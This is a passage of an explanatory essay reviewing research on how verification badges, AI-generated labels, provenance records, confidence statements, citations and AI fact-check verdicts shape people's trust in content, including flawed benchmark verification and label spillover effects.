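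In a follow-up survey of social media users in the United States, 66% said they would be willing to post suspicious news if they had a badge that would get them more engagement, compared with 43% without the badge. The question was hypothetical and mentioned engagement as well as the badge. The Weibo data are better evidence of behaviour, but they come only from people who had already posted fake news, so they can't be used to work out what share of all posts with a badge was false.

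### Problems that three experts had approved

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI models, carries its verification mark in its name. Each problem gives the model a real bug report from an open-source project, along with the old code. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three working independently on each, and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed fair.

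OpenAI re-examined part of the set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. Over a third of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions for unimportant reasons. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description had not asked for.

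OpenAI looked where unfair tests were most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. That rate amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. At most 84% of the "verified" problems were therefore sound, and the figure may be lower, since some of the problems that o3 solved could have tests that let wrong solutions pass.

Three independent experts may have approved so many flawed problems because a reviewer who reads a bug report next to its official solution can easily overlook that other solutions would work too. The later reviewers had a reason to suspect the tests, because they were looking at problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. Adding reviewers helps less if they all see the same material and are likely to miss the same thing.

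The mark also lost value, through no fault of the reviewers, because the problems and their solutions are public and the models that OpenAI tested had seen at least some of them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. A high score could therefore reflect memory instead of skill, even when the tests were fair.

In February, OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It later audited that set too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Of the 731 public problems, AI agents with a human making the final judgment identified 200 as broken, and engineers in a separate review identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Anyone who had switched because of it had relied on a mark that OpenAI gave before doing an audit of this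 kind.

### When the mark is missing

People also draw conclusions when a mark is missing. If a platform labels AI-generated videos, an unlabelled video may seem more likely to be real. That conclusion is less justified the more AI videos the platform fails to label.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether four platforms automatically labelled AI-generated images and videos in *Drowning in AI Slop*. In September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried hidden signals, such as metadata or an invisible watermark, that free tools could detect. The researchers posted the files on each platform that accepted the format and checked for an automatic label 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

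The results were better than those of an earlier test from 2026 by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. The two tests used different sets of AI tools, so only a large difference between their results is informative.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
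| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

These uploads were an easy case, since nobody had tried to remove the signals before upload. The platforms removed many of the signals afterward, so an AI video downloaded from one platform and posted on another may be harder to detect. Viewers can also miss a correct label, because Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in the post's description, where viewers have to click to find them.

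To study ordinary posts, the researchers collected 10,722 of them and examined 500 by hand. Of the 500, 400 came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". The researchers identified 43 of these 400 as deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated or altered content that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had the platform's AI label. Viewers need the label least on posts found by searching for words such as "aigenerated", but deepfakes among those posts had it more often, perhaps because creators who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to label it.

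On X, volunteers identify some AI-generated content through community notes. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of five years of posts with community notes, in which 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated content but only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions.

The audit is weaker evidence on whether the labels that do appear are correct. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs, and the platform labeled five posts without such signs. These could be false alarms or fakes too good for the researchers to spot. The 33% is uncertain for the same reason, since the best fakes may be missing from the 43.

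We can still estimate how much a missing label should reassure a viewer. Before checking for a label, a viewer should have given any of the 400 posts an 11% chance of being a deepfake. In the full collection, about 9% of posts from the same kind of search had a label. If the rate was similar among the 400, about 364 had no label, and 29 of those, or 8%, were deepfakes. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's suspicion by only about three percentage points. The researchers recorded what the platforms displayed, not what viewers concluded from it, so the audit cannot show whether a missing label reassures people more than it should.

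## Experiments with "AI-generated" labels and provenance records

Suppose a post correctly reports that Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* and illustrates the news with an AI-generated picture. An "AI-generated" label on the post would be accurate, but it would describe only the picture. Experiments can test whether readers distinguish between whether the picture is AI-generated and whether the news is true, and whether the label changes what they believe about unlabeled posts.

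### Labels on articles and headlines

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). The article looked like a BBC News report, and for half of the participants it ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it, next to a round "AI" icon. The participants were a random sample of the population, whereas most experiments on labels use volunteers from online panels.

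The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income changed by about 0.02 points and concern about online misinformation by about 0.01 points, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

Everyone in the experiment read the article, so we can't tell whether it persuaded anyone, or whether there was any persuasion for the label to undo. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) give a better test in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that the messages moved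 people's views by almost ten points. Most participants believed the label, but the messages were equally persuasive whether it named an AI or a human expert as the author. Readers may therefore consider a labelled text slightly less accurate and still let it change their minds.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, investigated why the label lowers belief. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans rated 16 headlines, half true and half false, some of them originals and others versions written by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered ratings by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a label reading "false", so people didn't treat the two as equivalent. The AI label had a similar effect whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the headline and whether it was true or false, so it lowered trust without helping people tell true headlines from false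 ones. The writing itself doesn't explain the drop, since participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label lowered ratings when it was defined as AI choosing the topic and writing the whole article, but not when AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. With no definition, participants reacted much as they did to the strongest definition, which suggests that people assume full automation unless told otherwise.

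Creators worry about the same assumption. One creator LeeYouk interviewed used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but did not disclose this, partly for fear that viewers would think AI had made the entire post and scroll past.

The penalty may also shrink as people get used to AI. Half of the participants in the British experiment first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. For them, the label reduced perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for the others. But The Debrief reports on a study in which the label could make AI-generated claims seem more factual, even when they were false.

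### True and false claims with real and AI-generated pictures

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in misleading posts with AI-generated images. It did not test true posts or real photographs.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested all four combinations of true or false claims with real or AI-generated images. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 news posts, each with a picture. One false claim, about a new species at Chernobyl, had a real photograph, and another, about a mob storming a hospital in Birmingham, had an AI image. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim, such as whether Lady Gaga would appear in *Wednesday*.

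One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A third saw the same label, but two posts in each set of six either had it wrongly or wrongly lacked it. Participants in the last two groups knew that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated.

The table shows how labels changed the odds that people believed a claim in the two groups that saw them, compared with the group that saw none. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

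| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 6 posts; odds of belief up about 4%, possibly by chance | 6 posts; odds of belief up about 17% |
| AI-generated image | 6 posts; odds of belief down about 20% | 6 posts; odds of belief down about 19% |

People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't, which is the effect supporters of labels hope for. But labels reduced the odds of belief in true claims with AI images about as much as in false ones, and they made people more likely to believe false claims with real photographs.

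With labels, people became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that d′, a measure of this ability, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, equivalent to a drop in AUC from about 0.63 to 0.61. The change is small and only just statistically significant, but it is no evidence that labels made people think harder about whether claims were true. Labels also did not affect people's confidence in their answers.

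It is less clear that participants were wrong to treat the label as evidence. Half of the experiment's claims with AI images were true, so the label carried no information about truth, but participants had no way of knowing this. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Fact-checking sites mostly cover dubious posts, but realistic AI images may well accompany false news more often than true news on social media too. If 80% of news posts with such images were false, a reader who would otherwise give a claim a 50% chance of being true should cut that to 20% on seeing the label. The participants' reaction would then have been far too weak. The experiment shows that readers use origin as a clue to truth, but measuring how good a clue it is would require counting posts on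 a real platform.

### How people respond to wrong labels

In the group that saw some wrong labels, people were still more likely to believe a claim, true or false, if its AI image had no label. The results for real photographs pointed the same way but could have been due to chance, because each person saw only four real photographs with a wrong label.

Participants relied on the labels even though many doubted them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images, though the question may have prompted that answer.

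Viewers often have no better evidence than the label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses were much the same for real and AI faces but varied with the label. Wrong labels produced a stronger response than no label in a signal that researchers associate with re-evaluation, so participants may have sensed some of the mismatches. The experiment did not test whether they would have acted on that feeling.

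Before the experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran five small discussion groups, where participants mostly worried about AI images without labels. One liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Some were surprised that a real photograph could get an AI label. After a group discussed pictures of 9/11 and the Holocaust, one participant realised the harm that wrong labels on historical photographs could do. The "doom" in the paper's title comes from that participant.

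### Why a label on one post changes belief in another

The real photographs in the correctly labelled group had no labels and had the same captions as in the group without any labels. Only the surrounding posts differed, so the rise in belief in false claims with real photographs is spillover from the labels on those posts.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) had already found something similar with fact-check warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines had a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The tags made these participants believe the tagged headlines somewhat less but the untagged ones more, including the other six false ones.

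It can be reasonable to trust a headline more because it has no warning. Suppose a platform has 1,000 headlines, half of them true. Fact-checkers examine 300 at random and put a warning on the 150 that are false. The other 850 headlines include all 500 true ones, so 59% of them are true. A reader who raises her confidence in an untagged headline from 50% to 59% is calibrated. But she also becomes more confident in the 350 false headlines that nobody checked, and if she assumes that fact-checkers have examined everything, she will trust them completely.

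If the fact-checkers also put "true" on the 150 true headlines they examined, half of the remaining 700 are true, so a missing tag no longer indicates whether a headline is true. Pennycook and colleagues tested this by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Warnings alone made people more willing to share untagged headlines. Adding "true" tags to some true headlines eliminated this effect and even reversed it slightly.

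The inference is weaker for AI labels. A missing fact-check warning can mean that someone checked the claim and found it true, but a missing AI label means at most that the picture is real, and real photographs can accompany false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people misread the label as a verdict on the claim and so took its absence as approval. They also suggest that labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. That would help explain why belief rose clearly only for false claims, since less careful readers would be more likely to miss what was wrong with them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

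The spillover from AI labels also needs more replication. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover with headlines, perhaps because readers respond differently to text and pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan as evidence both that labels can counter misinformation and that they have side effects.

Labelling one item may reassure people about the rest, whereas a general warning that doesn't identify the fake can make them suspect genuine items too. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched four real videos and one deepfake after being warned that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked only the deepfake, hardly better than choosing one video at random, and nearly half wrongly suspected more than one video.

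### When the claim depends on the video being real

Whether Lady Gaga appears in a series does not depend on how someone made the picture. But if a video of a person confessing to a crime is fake, there may have been no confession, so an origin label ought to remove whatever belief the video created.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral failing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced the judgments of people who had read the warning, even those who believed it.

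People who see a label saying where content came from can therefore still discount the content too much or too little. They doubt a true claim because its picture is labeled, even though the claim does not depend on the picture, but they don't fully discount a video whose only evidence is fake.

### Complete, incomplete and invalid provenance records

A provenance record gives more detail than a label, so it might help readers judge a claim. Feng and colleagues tested this by asking 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed twice, first without provenance records and then with an icon that opened a record of who had made and edited each picture or video.

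In about half of the feeds, every record was complete and valid. In the others, two posts had incomplete records, which can result from editing in software that doesn't support the system, and two had invalid records, which are a sign of tampering. The table shows how ratings on five-point scales changed in these mixed feeds. "Belief" means agreement with the claim that accompanied the picture or video.

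| Record | Trust, true claims | Belief, true claims | Trust, false claims | Belief, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and valid | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

Complete provenance records slightly increased belief in true claims and slightly reduced belief in false ones. Faulty records reduced belief in both, so they helped people judge false claims but misled them about true ones. Belief fell most for a genuine news picture with an invalid record.

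These figures rest on very few posts, and people may rate a post differently the second time for other reasons. A comparison between participants is more reliable. People who saw an invalid record on the genuine news picture lost about 1.1 points more trust in it than people who saw a valid record on the same picture. On a different genuine news picture, an incomplete record reduced trust by about half a point. But on a fake picture that combined several images, there was no clear difference between an incomplete record and a complete one, so the large fall in belief in that picture probably came from what the record showed about the editing.

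Some loss of trust after tampering is reasonable, but it is harder to justify for an incomplete record, which may only mean that an honest photographer used the wrong software. Feng and colleagues deliberately did not explain the terms, because platforms often introduce labels that way. Participants rated their own understanding at 4.1 out of 5, yet one suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Others wanted green and red icons to tell them which pictures to trust, which would strengthen the mistaken idea that a good record means the claim is true.

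A post can make a false claim even when its image has a perfect provenance record. One of the posts showed a real photograph of a meteor above a volcano, taken from an angle that made the meteor appear to be falling into it. The meteor probably landed about 10 kilometres away. The false impression came from the camera angle, so the photograph's editing history could not expose it.

There was a small spillover here too. Posts with valid records gained about 0.1 points more trust and belief when other posts in the feed had faulty ones. A valid record apparently looked better beside a faulty one, although it contained the same information.

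### Explaining how and why someone used AI

If people react badly to AI labels because they assume full automation, creators could explain what they used AI for. LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* lets creators list the technique and purpose, attach the original picture and mark the parts that AI changed. Viewers can open this information, blur the AI-made parts and see how often a creator has disclosed AI use. The creators who tried the system made the disclosure errors described earlier. LeeYouk also asked 15 viewers to judge nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, three with fully AI-generated images, three with partly edited images and three with original images.

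In 26 of the 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust that the picture was authentic, and ten of the 15 viewers gave at least one such rating. For an AI-generated image of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.5 out of 5 and trust averaged 1.7. Low trust seems right here, since an honest account of how someone invented a scene doesn't make it real. LeeYouk likewise argues that lower trust may be appropriate in such cases.

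In a survey afterwards, viewers rated the credibility of a fully generated example at 1.5, a partly edited one at 2.3 and an original at 4.3. But the pictures showed different things, and no group saw them with a plain AI label or without any disclosure, so the experiment can't show whether the extra detail improved viewers' judgment. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image, but they may have felt helped without judging better.

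The system could also reassure people too much. If a creator declares no AI use and the automatic detector finds none, the post gets the line "No AI involvement detected". LeeYouk tested the detector on 100 real photographs and 100 copies that AI had partly edited. It flagged only 35 of the edited pictures and wrongly flagged six of the real ones, so 65 of the 159 pictures that passed (41%) were edited. Viewers in the study saw no AI images that the detector had missed, because LeeYouk chose only ones it had caught.

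### Whether it is enough for labels to prevent deception

A defender of origin labels could object that most of these experiments judge them by the wrong standard, because the labels are meant to stop people from mistaking an AI image for a photograph, not to certify claims. EU law largely supports this view. According to a passage quoted by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms should consider marking generated or manipulated material that "falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful". The AI Act separately requires people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose the content's origin.

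Labels seem to achieve the narrower aim of telling people that AI was involved, when people see them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a comparison of ten label designs, all of which led people to think that AI had generated or edited the content. How often platforms apply labels is a separate problem.

The defence also justifies part of the drop in belief in true claims. Someone who believed the news about Lady Gaga because of a convincing picture should become less sure on learning that the picture is fake, even though the news is true. Others may have believed the claim less only because they dislike AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed no one the claims without pictures, so their experiment can't separate these reasons.

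The defence doesn't work for spillover. If AI labels on other posts lead a reader to believe a false caption under a real photograph, the labels have made that reader easier to deceive. In the model behind the first table, belief in false claims with real photographs rose by roughly three percentage points, about as much as it fell for false claims with AI images. If these estimates hold outside the experiment, labels would increase false beliefs overall wherever misleading posts with real photographs are clearly more common than misleading posts with AI images. Both estimates are uncertain, and nobody has shown that the effects are the same in ordinary scrolling.

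Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that the label indicates origin, not misinformation. Altay and Gilardi's definitions suggest that an explanation can reduce unwarranted distrust of labelled content, but they did not test whether it also prevents unwarranted trust in unlabelled content.

Another option is to label some real photographs as well, as Pennycook and colleagues did when they put "true" on some headlines. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose provenance record confirms it. Viewers would have less reason to assume that an unlabelled video is real. But they might read the new label as proof that the caption is true, and the photograph of the meteor above the volcano would qualify for it.

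## Experiments with confidence statements, citations and claims of checking in AI output

An AI system can mark its own output by adding a percentage to a caption, listing sources under an answer, or writing that it has tested its code. Experiments with blind people are a good place to start because blind people can't check a description against the picture, much as the deaf viewers in the caption interviews couldn't check captions against the speech.

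### Confidence statements in picture captions

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of captioning software that is now long out of date. In the first, the researchers watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that a computer had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that phrases such as "I'm 98% sure" showed how confident the software was.

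Participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that the country's best days were over. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman made sense of the mismatch by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said she trusted captions only 50% and asked her daughter about pictures before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have shared this one without asking.

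Another tweet, about Italy's treatment of gay people, had a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David and a caption about a person with a tennis racquet. One participant thought the tennis player might be gay. Another said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball, so he expected some errors, but not one this large. He also thought the confidence statements were the least useful part of the captions, because most people would know that a computer had written them.

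The second study was an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users each judged ten captioned tweets. MacLeod and colleagues varied whether the confidence statement stressed the chance of being right or the chance of being wrong, and whether it used numbers or words. For the same level of confidence, one participant might hear "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" and another "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat".

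Stressing the chance of error did not make people trust the captions less overall. Average trust was 3.9 out of 5, and the groups did not differ significantly. But stressing error did lower trust in the four captions that fitted their tweets badly, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. All four were at least partly wrong, so the extra doubt was justified. Participants who heard about possible errors also found these captions less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5) and the well-fitting ones more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Numbers and words worked about equally well.

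The wording therefore changed which captions people relied on, with little effect on their average trust. This small improvement in discrimination depended on whether a caption suited the tweet. A caption about a bear swimming suited a request for wildlife photographs, although the picture showed two otters. Another suited a supermarket's tweet but mentioned broccoli, although the picture showed pasta with basil. Stressing the chance of error did not significantly lower trust in the well-fitting captions. It would probably also not help a deaf viewer who is shown "fifteen" when the speaker said "fifty".

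The size of the confidence figure hardly affected trust. Four of the captions had confidence figures of at least 94% and four others had figures of at most 25%, but average trust was 2.0 for the first group and 1.96 for the second. Participants who ignored the figures missed some useful information, since all four low-confidence captions were wrong.

The high confidence figures were less useful. The software assigned 98% confidence to a caption describing a horse in a green field. The picture showed an alligator crossing a golf course, which readers could have guessed from the tweet. In the version meant to stress possible error in words, this caption began "There's no way I'm wrong about this". The figures did separate better captions from worse ones to some extent, but a reader who took them literally would have been far too confident in this caption.

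Meredith Ringel Morris, who worked on both studies, later said that how to turn such figures into something people can act on was an unsolved problem. In *AI and Accessibility* (Morris, 2020), she points out that the right threshold also depends on the use. An image search engine can show a doubtful label without much harm, but a blind pedestrian who relies on one may get hurt.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

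AI models now describe pictures in whole paragraphs, where most details may be right and one wrong. A reader could not tell from a single confidence figure for the paragraph which detail to doubt. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried using disagreement between descriptions instead. If a chair is red in some descriptions and pink in others, a blind reader has a reason to doubt the colour.

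Many blind people already compare AI descriptions of a picture by running it through several apps, which takes time. Chen and colleagues automated the comparison. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every picture three times, and another model compared the nine descriptions. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then judged descriptions of nine pictures each. They received a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a merged description with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed for the other three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

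| What participants received | Errors and guesses they identified | Sound claims they wrongly reported | Average reliability rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Summary and merged description | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues report that participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the summary as with one description. That figure counts everything participants reported, including matters of opinion and mistakes. The ratio is about five if we count only the errors and guesses in the table. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this, so the ratio exaggerates how much better participants became at spotting an error.

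The effect on trust in correct claims is less clear, because participants rated only the output as a whole. That rating fell by almost two points with the summary. Of their reports about errors and guesses, 88% were right with the summary, compared with 78% for a single description, so they did not simply start doubting everything. But they also wrongly reported 13 sound claims with the summary, compared with five for a single description. One participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. The map contained many figures, and the other models had picked different ones.

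The summary helped people find errors, but it also somewhat reduced their trust in claims that deserved it. Whether 3.93 was a better overall rating than 5.78 depends on how accurate the descriptions were, and Chen and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pictures. Before the experiment, the same people had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56. The questions were not identical, but the higher rating of 5.78 for a single description resembles the behaviour of the woman who said she trusted captions only 50% and then believed the one about the skateboarder.

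Participants who received only one description had little evidence for judging its reliability. Most of the problems they reported involved missing detail, and about a fifth involved hedging words. One participant judged the description of a chart about alcohol in Taylor Swift's songs very reliable because it had no "perhaps" or "there may be", yet that chart was among the images that produced the most factual errors. Plain, certain prose can therefore raise trust much as a high confidence figure would, even when no figure has been calculated.

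With the summary, disagreement prompted 112 of the 118 reports. The method will therefore miss errors that all the models make, and agreement may make those errors more convincing. One participant felt "pretty secure" about the points on which the models agreed. But the nine descriptions came from only three models, three from each, so they are not independent. Different models can also share a weakness, such as trouble with positions on a map. A similar problem arises when two iNaturalist users confirm the same suggestion from the site's AI.

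Comparing descriptions also takes effort. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the full list was too much to process, particularly with a screen reader, and 11 liked the summary best. They disagreed on how the summary should show the support for each detail. Five wanted model names, four wanted percentages, two wanted phrases such as "well-supported", and four wanted no indication of support.

Such a summary probably suits decisions with serious consequences better than everyday use. Of the 18 pictures that participants chose themselves, 14 related to such decisions, including pictures of medical information and the path of a tornado. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use by 11 blind people, who used the app Be My AI for ten days. They also wanted ways to verify answers when the stakes were high. But the app's answers were already more than ten times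 as long as their questions, and extra evidence would give them more to listen to.

### Citations under AI answers

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it may also raise their trust in the answer even if they never check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this in March 2024 with about 300 people (the paper gives a total of 303, but its group sizes add up to 305). Each participant entered ten questions and rated their trust in ChatGPT's short answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant to the answer or taken from other participants' questions.

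The researchers obtained each answer first and then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations could not have made the answers more accurate. Any increase in trust in the cited answers therefore came from the presence of the citations.

Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points in a statistical model that adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics. The gain was 0.27 points smaller for random citations, which leaves about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. But a gain that small could easily be due to chance, especially because the model treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people.

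Without these adjustments, the averages suggest a somewhat larger effect of citations in general. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, counting relevant and random citations together, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. The gain was similar in size to the difference between question types, with people trusting answers to factual questions about 0.37 points more than answers to other questions.

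Much of the gap in trust between relevant and random citations may come from chance differences between the groups of people. Participants saw only a number in brackets and had to move the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). On the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked the same. People who had discovered one irrelevant citation could have become suspicious of later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop in trust and found no significant one.

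People who checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. This suggests that seeing an irrelevant source can cancel the benefit of a citation. Answers whose citations people checked also received lower ratings overall. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its source, so their doubt may explain both the checking and the lower ratings.

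The standard for "checking" was also low. A participant who saw only a relevant-looking web address would not find out whether the page supported the answer, so the real rate of checking sources was probably below 9.77%. Participants in the Viblio study of YouTube citations also opened few sources.

Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show that people trusted the answers too much. If the answers deserved more trust than the 7.73 they received without citations, the increase in trust was in the right direction, but only by accident, because the citations were no evidence that the answers were better.

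People also seem to like citations when they use AI search for their own purposes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI search systems and choose the better one. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the sentence it was attached to. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning the users' vote. The association was nearly as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285), where zero means no association.

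These figures are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Systems that read more web pages also cite more of them, and the extra reading may improve their answers. Some users may also vote for an answer simply because they want more links to explore, so a vote is not a measure of trust. Still, the results suggest that the number of citations matters, whereas Ding and colleagues found no difference between one and five. The findings may differ because the voters compared two answers side by side, which can reveal a slight preference, as it did in the experiment with two contradictory posts and one badge.

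Users favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were less likely to favour those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or too old for questions about recent events. Some users may therefore have judged whether a source suited the question, even if they didn't check whether it supported the answer.

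Citations change how much people trust or prefer an answer, but neither study shows that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They would do so only if readers looked at the sources or if systems attached better citations to better answers. The summary of disagreements works differently because it shows readers which detail is doubtful.

### AI verdicts on other people's claims

AI systems can also mark content that people wrote. In *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025), 537 Americans judged a health post before and after seeing a verdict from an "AI assistant". Each person saw one of six posts, three of them true, and rated it from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true). The verdict appeared either as the word "true" or "false", or as a percentage with a pie chart. A short explanation covered either the post's content, such as its scientific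 correctness and writing style, or its context, such as the source's reputation.

The researchers had invented the assistant and written its verdicts, which always pointed in the right direction. People's ratings moved towards the verdicts by an average of 1.8 points for true posts and 3.4 for false ones. Among those who saw a "false" or "probably false" verdict, 56% went from believing the post to disbelieving it. Only 13% switched the other way after a favourable verdict, probably because most posts had already seemed believable.

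People found percentages more informative than plain verdicts and were more willing to use an assistant that gave percentages. But the two formats did not differ significantly in how much they changed opinions or how much people trusted the assistant. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to either outcome.

The researchers picked each post's percentage at random, between 60% and 95% for true posts and between 5% and 40% for false ones. The difference between a true post marked 60% and one marked 95% was therefore random. Higher percentages went with larger changes of opinion on true posts, but the percentage made no difference on false ones. Both results are difficult to interpret, because the sample sizes suggest that the analyses included people who had seen no percentage.

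Because the verdicts were never wrong, the experiment can't show whether people would reject incorrect ones, a limitation it shares with Horne's experiment with warnings. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) suggests that the risk of people accepting incorrect verdicts is serious.

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, studied an automatic checker that made real mistakes. They gave 22 people, most of them experienced with data and AI, an article about the film industry and the data behind it. The researchers had planted six claims in the article, of which three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data. Participants could use the checker, a chatbot, a searchable table and a tool for drawing charts. The checker wrote and ran code on the data,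 then displayed a badge with its verdict and a confidence figure.

For 79 verdicts on the planted claims, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues could compare the checker and the participant with the right answer.

| The claim was | Verdicts | Checker right | Participant right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The checker marked most of the other 17 misleading cases as "verified". The paper doesn't give an exact accuracy for that badge, but its counts imply that between 67% and 73% of the claims with it were true, compared with 57% across all 79 cases. The badge should therefore have made a reader who knew nothing else somewhat more confident, but far from certain. The 29 misleading cases are repeated checks of only two claims, so these percentages could be very different for another article.

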